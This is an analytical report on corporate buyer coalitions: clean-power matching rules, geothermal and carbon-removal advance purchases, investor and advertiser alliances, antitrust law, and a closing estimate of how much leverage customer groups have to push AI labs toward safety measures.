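In April 2026, a group of companies argued against the stricter rules in a joint letter asking GHG Protocol to make hourly matching and deliverability optional. The 48 corporate signatories, including Amazon, Apple and General Motors, had combined annual revenue of more than $4.7 trillion, according to ESG Today's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol*. The full list of more than 60 signatories also includes non-profits, consultancies and renewable developers such as Statkraft and Vattenfall. WattTime signed too, although in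 its complaint it criticizes the same proposal for doing too little about new plants.

The letter argues that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. John Powers of Schneider Electric, which also signed, said the proposal ignored the value of pooling a company's demand across a wide area. For example, a retailer might use 300,000 MWh a year, spread evenly over ten grid regions. Under annual matching, it could support one wind farm of about 85 MW. If it had to buy in each region, it would need ten contracts of under 9 MW each, which are harder to negotiate and less useful to a developer seeking a bank loan.

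Under the theory of change that GHG Protocol calls "Market Expansion", easy rules bring in more buyers, whose money speeds up the growth of renewable energy. Under the rival "Three Pillars" theory, purchases should match the buyer's use in time and place and come from new plants, so that buyers pay for clean power where and when customers need it. *Independent Standard Board* (2026), the minutes of the GHG Protocol board's July meeting, describes both theories.

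The choice between annual and hourly matching depends on how much annual matching achieves and how many buyers an hourly rule would drive away. If annual matching has a fifth of the effect of hourly matching, the hourly rule does more good as long as more than a fifth of buyers stay. Computer models put annual matching's share of the effect anywhere from about 2% in one American study to almost 80% in Germany, so the hourly rule might do more good even after losing nearly all its buyers, or only if it lost few of them. In these models, annual buyers also had to use new local plants, which many real buyers don't do, so the true share is probably lower.

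Nobody has measured how many buyers would leave. Companies are in the best position to know but have a reason to exaggerate. Mel Shank of Patagonia told Insurance Journal (2026) that the proposal would have "a chilling effect on investment in renewable energy". Henry Richardson of WattTime said the accounting burden would fall much more on small companies, although the proposed exemptions would spare most of them.

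Brander replied that the current rules let companies claim electricity they could not physically have used. Michael Gillenwater, whose wind-farm study found little effect from certificates, faulted the letter for implying that annual matching was good, but he doubted that the proposed changes would add clean capacity either. His objection applies to the October proposal more than to the Three Pillars theory, which includes new plants.

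### What the board did in July 2026

At the board's 14 July meeting, GHG Protocol's staff suggested a way to keep both theories. Companies would report two market-based figures, each with its own requirements and each entitling them to make a different claim. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board supported the idea in principle. The minutes record no formal decision, though GHG Protocol wrote two weeks later that the board had set the direction. The working group now has to develop the details.

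The board has not decided whether companies must report both figures, may choose one, or must report one and may add the other. If both are optional, a company could report only the more flattering one. If both are mandatory, it could still advertise whichever looks better, as companies already can with their location-based and market-based figures.

The Three Pillars figure could end up stricter than the October proposal because it would cover new plants as well as time and place. But GHG Protocol only writes the accounting rules. Regulators and programmes that set targets or collect disclosures will decide which figures to use, according to GHG Protocol (2026). Trellis reports that SBTi, which sends an observer to the board, has made hourly matching optional under its new corporate net-zero standard, at least for now. Unless SBTi changes this, a company could perform badly on hourly matching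 and still meet an approved climate target.

Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) forecast a second consultation later in 2026 and a final standard in 2027. GHG Protocol's FAQ from the same week in July gives a newer timetable, with the consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and the standard in the last quarter of 2028. The delay comes from a decision to merge the rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies can therefore keep matching annually until at least late 2028, six years after the revision began.

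### RE100's faster changes

RE100 changed its rules faster. Its age limit for power plants went from consultation to enforcement in about two years, and its rule against plants that burn renewable fuel with coal takes effect in 2027. RE100 only has to persuade companies that chose to join it, while GHG Protocol has to write rules that companies of every size can follow and governments can use in law.

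RE100 still had about 440 members more than a year after its age limit took effect, so the limit doesn't seem to have driven many away. This is weak evidence that a stricter rule need not shrink the market, because RE100's exemptions softened the change and hourly matching would cost many companies far more.

RE100's age limit would reject most certificates from a 1965 dam, but RE100 would let a company use solar power to cover its electricity use at night. GHG Protocol's October proposal would accept the dam's certificates but not let solar power cover nighttime use. A company that followed both rules would come closer to the kind of purchase that worked in the models, although it could still buy from a 14-year-old wind farm.

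### The dispute over forest carbon

The biggest dispute over GHG Protocol's governance began with forest carbon. In spring 2025, a working group sent the board two proposals for counting the carbon from harvesting trees and buying wood, one from independent scientists and one from landowners and the forest industry. The board could not agree on either, so GHG Protocol published its land standard in January 2026 without a rule on forest carbon.

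Cullenward and Heather Keith, a forest ecologist on the board, filed a formal complaint. The blog reddmonitor published the letter in which Cullenward resigned from the board on 8 June, in *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has “delegated forest carbon accounting standards”*. He alleges in the letter that the board heard from outside experts presented as neutral without learning that an industry complaint had named them as likely supporters of its position. The chair of the Steering Committee closed Cullenward's complaint with a confidential response. A GHG Protocol spokesperson said an independent review had found "some process shortcomings" but no material breach of the rules.

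A scientist at the World Resources Institute also resigned amid disagreement over forest carbon, according to Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026). Outsiders can't judge Cullenward's allegations properly because GHG Protocol has not published the complaint, its response or the two proposals.

Cullenward's criticism of the secrecy is easier to confirm. Board members sign non-disclosure agreements and vote by secret ballot. GHG Protocol publishes complaints from outsiders, such as CEBA and WattTime, but its procedure does not require it to publish complaints from its own board. Disclosure has improved somewhat. When he published his study in April, the board had released no minutes since its first meeting in September 2024. The minutes for July 2026 are public and give the vote totals, but not how each member voted.

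The ISO merger could make part of the work less open. New working groups that GHG Protocol runs jointly with ISO don't have to disclose their members, and they have weaker rules for balancing interests. For now, the Scope 2 working group, whose members are public, still handles the electricity rules.

The electricity rules show that having seats on the board doesn't guarantee companies the outcome they want. The board proposed hourly matching almost unanimously, but 82% of the companies that rated it were opposed. The board moved towards a compromise only after the consultation. Ani Dasgupta, president of the World Resources Institute, argues that even the strongest voluntary standard has limited impact if nobody uses it, which is a reason for this kind of caution. His argument is weaker where the law requires companies to use the standard.

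In October 2026, more than 40 organisations and experts backed ten principles for the bodies that write corporate standards, including balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. Dasgupta welcomed the principles as broadly in line with GHG Protocol's own. Net Zero Climate's *Governing Climate Credibility*, an Oxford review of GHG Protocol, SBTi, ISO and two other standard-setters, found that all five were committed to good governance but needed long-term funding to build it. If GHG Protocol stopped taking money from the companies that use its rules, it would first have to find other funders.

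## Buyers as first customers and as a voice in policy

Buyers can change supply in two ways that purchase totals do not measure. They can order something that nobody yet sells at scale, and they can press governments to change the rules for everyone.

### Ordering geothermal power before the plant exists

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price or volume if it meets a specification. It suits a technology that is expensive mainly because few people have built it. Engineers learn from the first plants how to build cheaper ones, but later customers get most of the benefit, so few companies want to buy first. Like a PPA, the promise gives the supplier future income to borrow against. A buyer that pays only on delivery loses little if the product never arrives.

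Google has made such promises for a new kind of geothermal power. Ordinary geothermal plants need hot rock with natural cracks that water can flow through, which few places have. Fervo Energy, a Houston company, drills horizontal wells into hot rock and makes the cracks itself, using methods from the shale gas industry. Water heats up in the rock and drives a power plant at the surface. The output doesn't depend on the weather, so it can supply power during the nights that lower Google's hourly score.

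The first plant, a 3 MW pilot in Nevada, has supplied the local grid since 2023, according to Fervo Energy's May 2026 prospectus. A 115 MW plant in the same state was supposed to follow, but Google buys its power in Nevada through a utility, NV Energy. In June 2024 the two companies asked the state's regulator to approve an arrangement based on a new rate, the Clean Transition Tariff, for large customers willing to pay a premium for round-the-clock clean power from new plants. Utility Dive reports that under the plan, NV Energy buys the geothermal power from Fervo and sells it to Google at a set rate, and Google gets credit on its bills for the plant's energy and capacity.

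According to the American Public Power Association, the filing also says that the arrangement must not raise costs for other customers and that the supply period starts only when the plant does. The regulator, PUCN, lists 2030 as the plant's opening date. In 2026 the site was ready for construction, Canary Media reported, so the Nevada order had produced a tariff and a plan but no electricity beyond the pilot's.

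Fervo's plant in Utah is further along. It delivered its first power to the grid in September 2026 (Blum 2026, *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid*). Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* called it a milestone but noted that the industry still has to bring down its high costs.

Google can take only part of the credit for this plant. It signed a contract there in August 2026, when 500 MW was already under construction. According to Fervo Energy's *Form 8-K* (2026), Google will buy the output of a further 396 MW for 15 years, in four stages from late 2028. By May, Fervo already had binding contracts for 658 MW, including with the utility Southern California Edison and the oil company Shell. Google's Nevada plant accounted for 115 MW of that. Google was the early customer whose pilot showed that the method worked, but other buyers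 signed for most of the power from the first large plants. Nobody can tell whether they would have done so without the pilot.

Fervo has not published the price Google will pay in Utah. Its finance chief told S&P Global that the company's prices run from $100 to $130 per MWh and that 15 years is a good contract length for raising money. Those prices are four to five times the average PPA price in O'Shaughnessy's data on voluntary purchases, though most of those contracts were for wind and solar power, which can't supply a data centre at all hours. At Fervo's quoted prices, Google would pay between $310 million and $410 million a year if the Utah plant runs 90% of the time.

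Some evidence suggests that costs fall with practice. Fervo reports that between 2022 and 2025 it cut drilling times by about 75% and the cost per foot by about 70%, though these figures come from a document meant to sell shares. The contracts appear near the front of the same document, and the share sale raised $1.89 billion.

The largest numbers in the announcements are the least certain. Google has an option on about 600 MW more in Utah, but the two companies would still have to negotiate a contract. They also signed a non-binding 3 GW framework agreement in March 2026. Google's firm orders come to 511 MW, and only the pilot is running for Google so far.

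Advanced nuclear power has attracted corporate money too. Amazon backs X-energy, a reactor developer that sold shares to the public in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). This backing helps pay for engineering, but unlike an order for electricity, it gives a bank no information about what the finished reactor will earn. An executive at XGS, another geothermal company, told S&P Global that new reactors face more uncertainty than geothermal plants over the next five years. This is plausible, but XGS competes with nuclear developers.

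### A fund for carbon removal

Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it for a very long time, for example by pumping it underground. Hardly anyone needs to buy it, because few laws require it. Frontier, a fund owned by the payments company Stripe, tries to create demand by committing in advance to buy it. Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* traces this approach to a pneumococcal vaccine that funders promised in advance to buy for low-income countries. Frontier credits that promise with saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

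Buyers tell Frontier how much they want to spend each year, and Frontier pools the money and chooses suppliers. A supplier must store carbon for more than 1,000 years, have a path to costing less than $100 per ton, and remove carbon that would otherwise have stayed in the air. Suppose three companies commit a total of $320 million and Frontier signs contracts for 800,000 tons at $400 per ton. If suppliers deliver only a tenth of those tons, the buyers pay $32 million and keep the rest.

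These pay-on-delivery contracts make up most of the fund. Frontier also makes small prepaid purchases from young companies, and its *AB 1305 Disclosure* warns that buyers get no money back if those companies fail.

Frontier began in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. In June 2026 it added $915 million from companies including Google, H&M and the AI lab Anthropic (Frontier, *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). By October it had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, or $370 per ton on average. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of the total, and more than two-thirds of that came after November 2025 (Frontier, *Progress*, 2026). Delivery is slow but much better than in 2024, when Latitude Media counted 1,716 tons delivered out of nearly 600,000.

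Prices are still far above Frontier's goal of $100 per ton. In its first orders for direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air, buyers agreed to pay one company $20 million for 45,500 tons and another $26.6 million for 26,900 tons (Smart Energy Decisions' *Stripe, Spotify Sign Two Offtake Agreements*). That is about $440 and $990 per ton. Frontier now expects the technology to cost $200 to $300 per ton even at very large scale, which would miss the goal. Early orders can therefore be useful even when a technology disappoints, because buyers learn which technologies to drop.

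Frontier's best evidence that it made a difference is how often its members bought first. Its *Annual update 2024* reports that they were the first customer of 26 of the 33 companies Frontier had paid in advance, and the first to sign a long-term contract in 9 of 11 cases. This is much stronger evidence than any certificate buyer has. It doesn't prove that no one else would have bought if Frontier hadn't, and Frontier admits that picking the right companies matters more than being first.

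### When the biggest customer slows down

By April 2026, Microsoft had contracted for 36.4 million tons of carbon removal, about 20 times as much as Frontier. Johnstone, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal*, found that Microsoft bought more than 80% of the credits from newer removal methods in 2024 and 2025. Across the market, buyers contracted for 30.2 million tons from these methods in 2025, and suppliers received credits for 1.25 million tons of completed removals. Johnstone and colleagues called the dependence on so few buyers a critical vulnerability.

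Carbon removal suppliers found out how vulnerable they were in April 2026, when Microsoft employees told at least three developers that the company was shelving contracts still under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). Microsoft's sustainability chief replied that the company had only adjusted its pace, according to S&P Global's *CDR buying not ended; removals 'one piece' of decarbonization* (2026). By August its purchases were 80% lower than a year earlier, according to Loupia's *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Microsoft had spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure in the previous quarter.

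One market participant told S&P Global that deals that were signed or nearly signed mostly went ahead. Signed orders therefore protected suppliers fairly well, but expected orders did not.

Frontier expects carbon removal at the scale it has in mind to cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is more than voluntary buyers could pay. Each new Frontier deal must now have a credible route to demand created by governments, through carbon markets, regulation or public purchasing. In this plan, corporate buyers pay for carbon removal until those policies are in place.

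### RE100 and South Korea's 100 gigawatts

RE100 has lobbied in South Korea as well as China. At the end of 2025 the South Korean government said it would prioritise a goal of 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030. Climate Group writes that its corporate demand and policy work "have translated into" the target.

Several of the events behind this claim were public. In May 2025, a month before President Lee Jae-myung took office, the head of RE100 asked on national television for renewables to supply at least 33% of electricity by 2030. In his inaugural speech, Lee promised a society centred on renewable energy and named RE100 as a way to make Korean companies more competitive. Climate Group also sent letters to the government, paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement with a partner, and met two of the president's senior advisers in September.

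The link between these efforts and the target is Climate Group's own interpretation. The president had announced his direction before the September meeting, so the campaign may have been asking for something he was already inclined to do. The target also differs from what RE100 asked for on television. If the 100 gigawatts were mostly solar panels producing 15% of their maximum output on average, they would generate about 130 TWh a year, which is a little over a fifth of South Korea's electricity and well short of a third.

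RE100 has a stronger case for having influenced a narrow rule change than a national target. South Korea removed the minimum size for PPAs with plants on a customer's own site, and RE100 had recommended that specific change, although other groups may have asked for it too. The president's speech also suggests that RE100 had influence before any meeting. Korean politicians seem to have accepted that exporters need renewable power to compete, and foreign customers' pledges are one likely reason.

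There is little independent evidence on how corporate buyers affect energy law. Egli and colleagues compared RE100 members' projected demand in 2030 with a World Bank score for each country's energy regulation. Members would need only about 2% of the average country's renewable supply, and many buy certificates from abroad, so the researchers expect little effect on policy in most countries. They found 12 countries, including Saudi Arabia and Singapore, where members' demand would be unusually high and regulation was weaker than average. Members there have a reason to lobby and enough demand for governments to listen. The researchers still think RE100 may have one of its largest effects through policy, but they did not test whether it had changed any law.

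The Nevada tariff is a better-documented case of a buyer changing the rules. Google and NV Energy filed a request with a regulator, and the record shows who asked for what. The regulator had to consider the effect on other customers. The change was much smaller than a national energy target.

### Buyers on the other side

Companies that buy clean power don't always want stricter rules, as the joint letter against mandatory hourly matching showed. RE100 bans lobbying for fossil fuels or against renewable electricity, but members can still oppose rules that would make their own clean power claims harder to make. A company can also belong to a trade association that lobbies for fossil fuels. To enforce such a ban, a coalition would have to check the lobbying of its members' associations as well as the members' own statements.

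Buyers can also weaken a policy without lobbying against it. *Microsoft's Clean Energy Reversal Collides With Virginia's Climate Goals* (Paullin, 2026) reports that Microsoft backed away from a key climate promise during a data-centre boom in Virginia. This is not evidence that Microsoft opposed the state's energy law. But a government that bases its targets partly on corporate promises has a problem if companies change their minds when their electricity use rises sharply.

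### What sets these orders apart from certificates

Suppose a company has $10 million a year to spend on clean electricity. It could buy certificates for 5 million MWh from existing wind farms at $2 per MWh. Or it could buy geothermal power at a premium of $65 per MWh over a market price of $35, and the $10 million would cover the premium on about 154,000 MWh, the output of a 20 MW plant. The certificates would add more than 30 times as much to the company's annual total of clean electricity, but the geothermal order is far more likely to lead to a new plant.

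An advance order also lets the buyer check whether it worked. The buyer can see whether a geothermal plant opens, and Frontier pays its suppliers once they have removed the carbon. A renewable energy certificate offers no such check, because the power was generated before the sale.

Microsoft paused buying unbundled renewable energy certificates in 2025 and slowed its carbon removal orders a year later. The certificates came from existing plants, whose owners still had good reason to run them, but carbon removal developers lost contracts they had been counting on to build their projects.

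## What holds a buyer coalition together and what the law allows

Microsoft could slow its purchases because its promise to buy was voluntary. A coalition that rests on such promises lasts only as long as its members think they gain from belonging, and some have collapsed when membership became a legal risk.

### Why companies join

Some of the reasons are commercial. A long-term contract protects a company from jumps in the price of power, and South Korean exporters have foreign customers who want renewable electricity in their supply chains. Companies also hope that a pledge will improve their reputation, including with investors.

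An event study of 77 companies that joined RE100 tested the last of these reasons by comparing each company's share return around the announcement with the return predicted from wider market movements. In the three days around the announcement, the shares returned 0.39% more than predicted, or about $195 million for a company worth $50 billion. American companies gained slightly more than others, but size, industry and profitability made no difference.

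The gain in share price also did not depend on how soon a company promised to reach 100% renewable energy. The prices cover only three days, so they cannot show whether the gain lasted. Companies that expected their investors to object probably never joined, so a reluctant company might gain nothing by joining.

### Free-riding and missed targets

A company that pays for cleaner power shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose it uses 1 million MWh a year in California and matches 84% of that use hour by hour with clean power, at the premium of $8 per MWh that Xu and colleagues estimated. It spends an extra $8 million a year, while a competitor that spends nothing benefits equally from the lower emissions. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965. Each member of a group has a reason to leave the cost to the others, even if all of them would be better off sharing it.

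A company can also free-ride inside the coalition. It could cover the same 1 million MWh by buying certificates at $2 each, for $2 million, and be listed as a member alongside a company that took on the price risk of a 15-year contract.

Coalitions have few ways to punish this. RE100's interim targets expose delay sooner, but a member that misses them pays no fine. Investors may not punish missed targets either. Hastreiter (2025), in *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?*, cites research by Jiang and colleagues that found no evidence of a penalty for missing emissions targets. A company can therefore gain a little from making a promise and may face no penalty for breaking it.

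### What 700 investors achieved

Climate Action 100+, the world's largest investor coalition on climate change, is a good test of whether size can make up for a coalition's weak discipline. Its members press large polluters such as Exxon Mobil to disclose their climate risks, set emissions targets and make their boards responsible for both. It began in December 2017 with 225 investors and had more than 700 by 2023, which together managed $68 trillion. Over the same period, the average share of a target company that members owned rose from 4% to 19.5%.

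Hastreiter compared the target companies with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after the campaign began. The coalition picked its first 100 targets purely by emissions, and companies could not volunteer or opt out. It then added 61 more by judgement, without publishing a clear rule, so investors may have favoured companies that were already likely to act.

The campaign made companies' targets more ambitious, but it had no measurable effect on their emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel, or on how much they wrote about climate in their annual reports. The table shows how much more ambitious the targets became than those of similar companies, in standard deviations, which measure how widely targets vary within an industry.

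| Target year | All target companies | First 100 | Later 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| 2035 | 0.30 | No clear effect | 0.61 |
| 2050 | 0.66 | 0.42 (weak evidence) | 1.16 |

Companies promised more for years when their current managers will probably have left, but nothing extra for the near future. Most of the effect came from companies that investors had chosen by judgement. Hastreiter considers whether investors went for easy wins, but adds that picking responsive companies is a sensible use of limited time. Investors he interviewed called it part of the "art of engagement".

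Companies did not generally respond more strongly when members owned more of their shares, and Hastreiter found no sign that the campaign spread to other companies in members' portfolios. That should caution any coalition that advertises its members' combined size. However, Climate Action 100+ did not explicitly ask for emissions cuts until 2023, after most of the emissions data end, so an effect may still appear. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies the coalition with data, which makes a negative result more credible.

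Climate Action 100+ does not publicly call on its members to sell their shares, so the study measured the effect of coordinated requests. A coordinated refusal to pay might work better, but it is much riskier legally.

### The advertisers' alliance

The closest precedent for customers who want safer technology is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a group of advertisers. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, launched it in 2019 to keep advertisements away from harmful online content, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). Its members included some of the world's biggest advertisers and the six largest advertising agencies.

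The alliance adopted a "brand safety floor", a list of content that no advertiser should support. The list began with uncontroversial categories such as online piracy and spam. In June 2022 it grew to include misinformation, a far more contested category, according to Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026).

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, later that year. In *Plaintiff X Corporation's Response to Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2025), X Corp. alleges that at least 18 GARM advertisers had stopped advertising on the platform by December and that dozens more cut their spending. It quotes membership terms in which advertisers "agree to adopt" GARM's solutions, and argues that this was a promise to boycott platforms that fell short. Ørsted, a Danish wind-farm developer, told GARM that it had stopped advertising because of the alliance's recommendations.

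Other emails suggest the opposite. GARM's head told an advertiser that such decisions were entirely up to each member, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, which openly sides with the advertisers. Many companies also had their own reasons to worry about what would appear beside their advertisements, so their leaving at about the same time does not prove an agreement.

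X sued in August 2024. Two days later GARM halted its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

### The lawsuits

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's case in March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed. She found that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). No rival of X had organised the boycott to win its business, and GARM did not act as a reseller between X and the advertisers. In her view, customers had decided not to buy. The same Texas court dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, partly because Rumble had filed it in the wrong place, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

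The World Federation of Advertisers settled with X in July 2026 and said it would not revive GARM or create a similar programme. X is still appealing to reinstate its claims against ten advertisers. The US Department of Justice supports the appeal, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

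The ruling is open to a serious objection. The American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief supporting neither side, argues that the judge treated two questions as one: whether a supplier's lost sales are the kind of loss it may sue over, and whether the boycott harmed competition at all. The institute thinks X has shown enough on the first and takes no position on the second. Yun (2026) argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that when members of a trade association bargain jointly for better terms, the harm falls directly on the company they bargain with. If the appeals court agrees, a supplier could sue a group of its customers even if none of the supplier's competitors was involved.

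The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, got further by pursuing the advertising agencies. Agencies compete for clients partly by offering better ways to keep advertisements off harmful pages. In April 2026, the FTC and eight states alleged that WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had stopped competing on this by agreeing with their rivals on a common minimum standard. The three companies settled the same day without admitting liability. Omnicom and IPG had already accepted an order in 2025 as part of their merger, and a later settlement with Havas put all six largest agencies under such orders, according to the FTC.

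The April orders last ten years and forbid the agencies to agree with one another to restrict business with publishers because of the publishers' news or political content. An agency may still follow a list that a client has expressly asked for, but may not offer that list to other clients. The orders mainly concern political views, journalistic standards and diversity policies, so a technical safety standard would be further from the FTC's current concerns. But the underlying theory is broader, because it treats an agreement between competitors about the quality of their service much like an agreement about price. According to the Law360 column, the same pattern appears in finance, insurance and technology.

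### Banks and asset managers leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group founded in 2021, asked banks to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments. It had nearly 150 members at its peak but began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Insurance Journal reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust rules.

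In October 2025 the remaining members voted to close the alliance. Its guidance on setting targets stayed public, so banks can still follow it. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative had suspended its work earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock left, according to ESG Dive.

Climate Action 100+ also lost several large American asset managers in 2024, the year a congressional committee accused it of being a "climate cartel". It still had more than 600 members in July 2025. The size of members' stakes made little difference to its results, so it may have lost less influence than headlines suggested. Hastreiter suggests that a smaller coalition whose members agree more closely might even do better, but nobody has tested this.

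The legal threat and the change in politics both pushed members toward leaving, so their effects are hard to separate. Either way, the members with the most business in the United States, including some of the largest, had the most to lose by staying.

### What competition law forbids and tolerates

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company acting alone may refuse to buy from a supplier for almost any reason. If several companies agree to refuse, courts may treat the agreement as a group boycott, which can be illegal even if some members never act on it.

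A court can find that buyers agreed to a boycott even if none of them signed a promise. In *Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association v. United States* (1914), a timber retailers' association sent its members a list of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. The members had not promised to avoid those wholesalers and faced no penalty for buying from them. The Supreme Court still found an illegal boycott, because the list's obvious purpose was to make members stop buying from those wholesalers.

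A good cause gives a boycott only partial legal protection. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi as political expression. In 1990, it refused the same protection to lawyers who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the government paid them more. Buyers who want a supplier to protect the public fall somewhere between these cases, particularly if they also expect to benefit as customers.

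Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. In 2015, for example, the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to stop selling the cheapest kind of chicken, because it judged that consumers valued the birds' better treatment at less than the extra cost.

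The European Commission's 2023 guidelines give groups more room to write sustainability standards. A standard is unlikely to raise concerns if any competitor can help write it, nobody has to adopt it, and members can go further than it requires. The group also must not share sensitive commercial information unnecessarily, and the standard must either not raise prices significantly or cover no more than 20% of the market. Companies may also share a database of suppliers with good or bad practices, as long as it doesn't require them to buy from or avoid any supplier.

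Suppose twenty retailers publish a common definition of clean power and a model contract, and each then negotiates with its own suppliers. American and European competition law usually allow this, although the retailers should not discuss the prices they pay. RE100 works similarly, since its members agree on what counts as renewable and choose their own suppliers. If the retailers instead agree that none of them will buy from a particular utility until it closes a coal plant, they have agreed to refuse to deal. Circulating a list of bad utilities and hinting that members should act on it would be risky in both places, though less so in Europe.

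Customers of an AI lab could write a shared safety standard on the same terms. Companies that resell a lab's models would have to be more careful because they compete with one another for clients, which would put them in a similar position to the advertising agencies.

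## How much leverage buyers have over AI labs

Buyers can write a shared standard more easily than they can get a lab to adopt it. A lab will adopt one under pressure only if refusing would hurt it more, which depends on who pays the lab, how easily those customers could leave and who would replace them.

### Who pays the labs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-documented finances of any AI lab because it had to disclose them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

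Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use its models through a programming interface and pay for each token, a chunk of text a few letters long. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts usage fees at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The other 21% came from subscriptions, which both individuals and companies buy.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and books the cloud company's share as an expense. If a customer pays $100 through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue.

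OpenAI depends more on consumers. They supplied about 60% of its revenue at the start of the year, but businesses had overtaken them by August, months earlier than OpenAI expected, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its annualised figures are less reliable than its quarterly ones. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that the annualised figure was cut from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting.

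Governments also buy AI, but Sacra's breakdown does not list them separately. No customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so no government did either, unless its agencies were counted as separate customers.

A few customers still provide much of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest provided about 25% over those nine months and 21% in the third quarter. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year and together supplied 74% of that year's revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million each. RE100 needed more than 400 companies to reach 2% of the world's electricity use, so a much smaller group could matter to an AI lab.

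### When a lab gains by conceding

A lab that cares only about profit should accept a buyer coalition's demand if:

chance of leaving × yearly spending × share not replaced × profit margin × years lost > cost of the safety measure

The chance of leaving includes only the increase caused by a refusal, since some customers would leave anyway. The share not replaced is the fraction of lost sales that the lab cannot make up by selling to someone else. The profit margin is the share of each dollar of sales that the lab keeps after paying to serve the customer. It does not subtract research costs, because the lab pays those whether or not the customer stays.

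In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is a margin of roughly 85%, though it is lower on sales through cloud companies, which take a share.

Suppose 100 customers that each spend $10 million a year ask Anthropic to let outside experts test every model before release, and say they will leave if it refuses. Together they spend $1 billion a year. Anthropic thinks there is a 10% chance that they would go, and that it would lose their business for two years and replace only a fifth of it. Refusing then has an expected cost of:

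10% × $1 billion × 80% × 85% × 2 = $136 million

If testing costs $20 million, Anthropic should agree to a buyer coalition's request for it. But the same coalition could not get Anthropic to delay a new model by a month if the delay cost 5% of that month's sales. Anthropic sold about $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter, so losing 5% of a month's sales would reduce its profit by $240 million.

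The chance of leaving, the two years and the costs of the measures are assumptions. The result is most sensitive to the share of sales the lab can replace.

### When another customer is waiting

A lab with spare computing capacity loses all of a departing customer's payments, even if it is growing, because it could have served both that customer and the new ones. A lab that has run out of capacity has to turn customers away, so when one leaves, it can serve the next in the queue. The departure makes room for another buyer, which is the reverse of displacement in electricity.

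The table keeps the 10% chance, the 85% margin and the two years, and changes only who threatens to leave and how much of the lost business the lab can replace. The annual spending figure for the five largest customers is four times what they spent in the third quarter, which was 21% of that quarter's revenue.

| Who threatens to leave | Yearly spending | Expected loss if the lab replaces 20% | Expected loss if the lab replaces 90% |
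|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customers at $10 million each | $1 billion | $136 million | $17 million |
| Five largest customers | $14.2 billion | $1.9 billion | $240 million |

When capacity is scarce, Anthropic would lose less if the 100 customers took their business elsewhere than if it paid $20 million for outside testing. The customers' threat fails once Anthropic expects to replace about 88% of their business. The five largest customers could still get the testing, but a month's delay would cost Anthropic about as much as losing their business.

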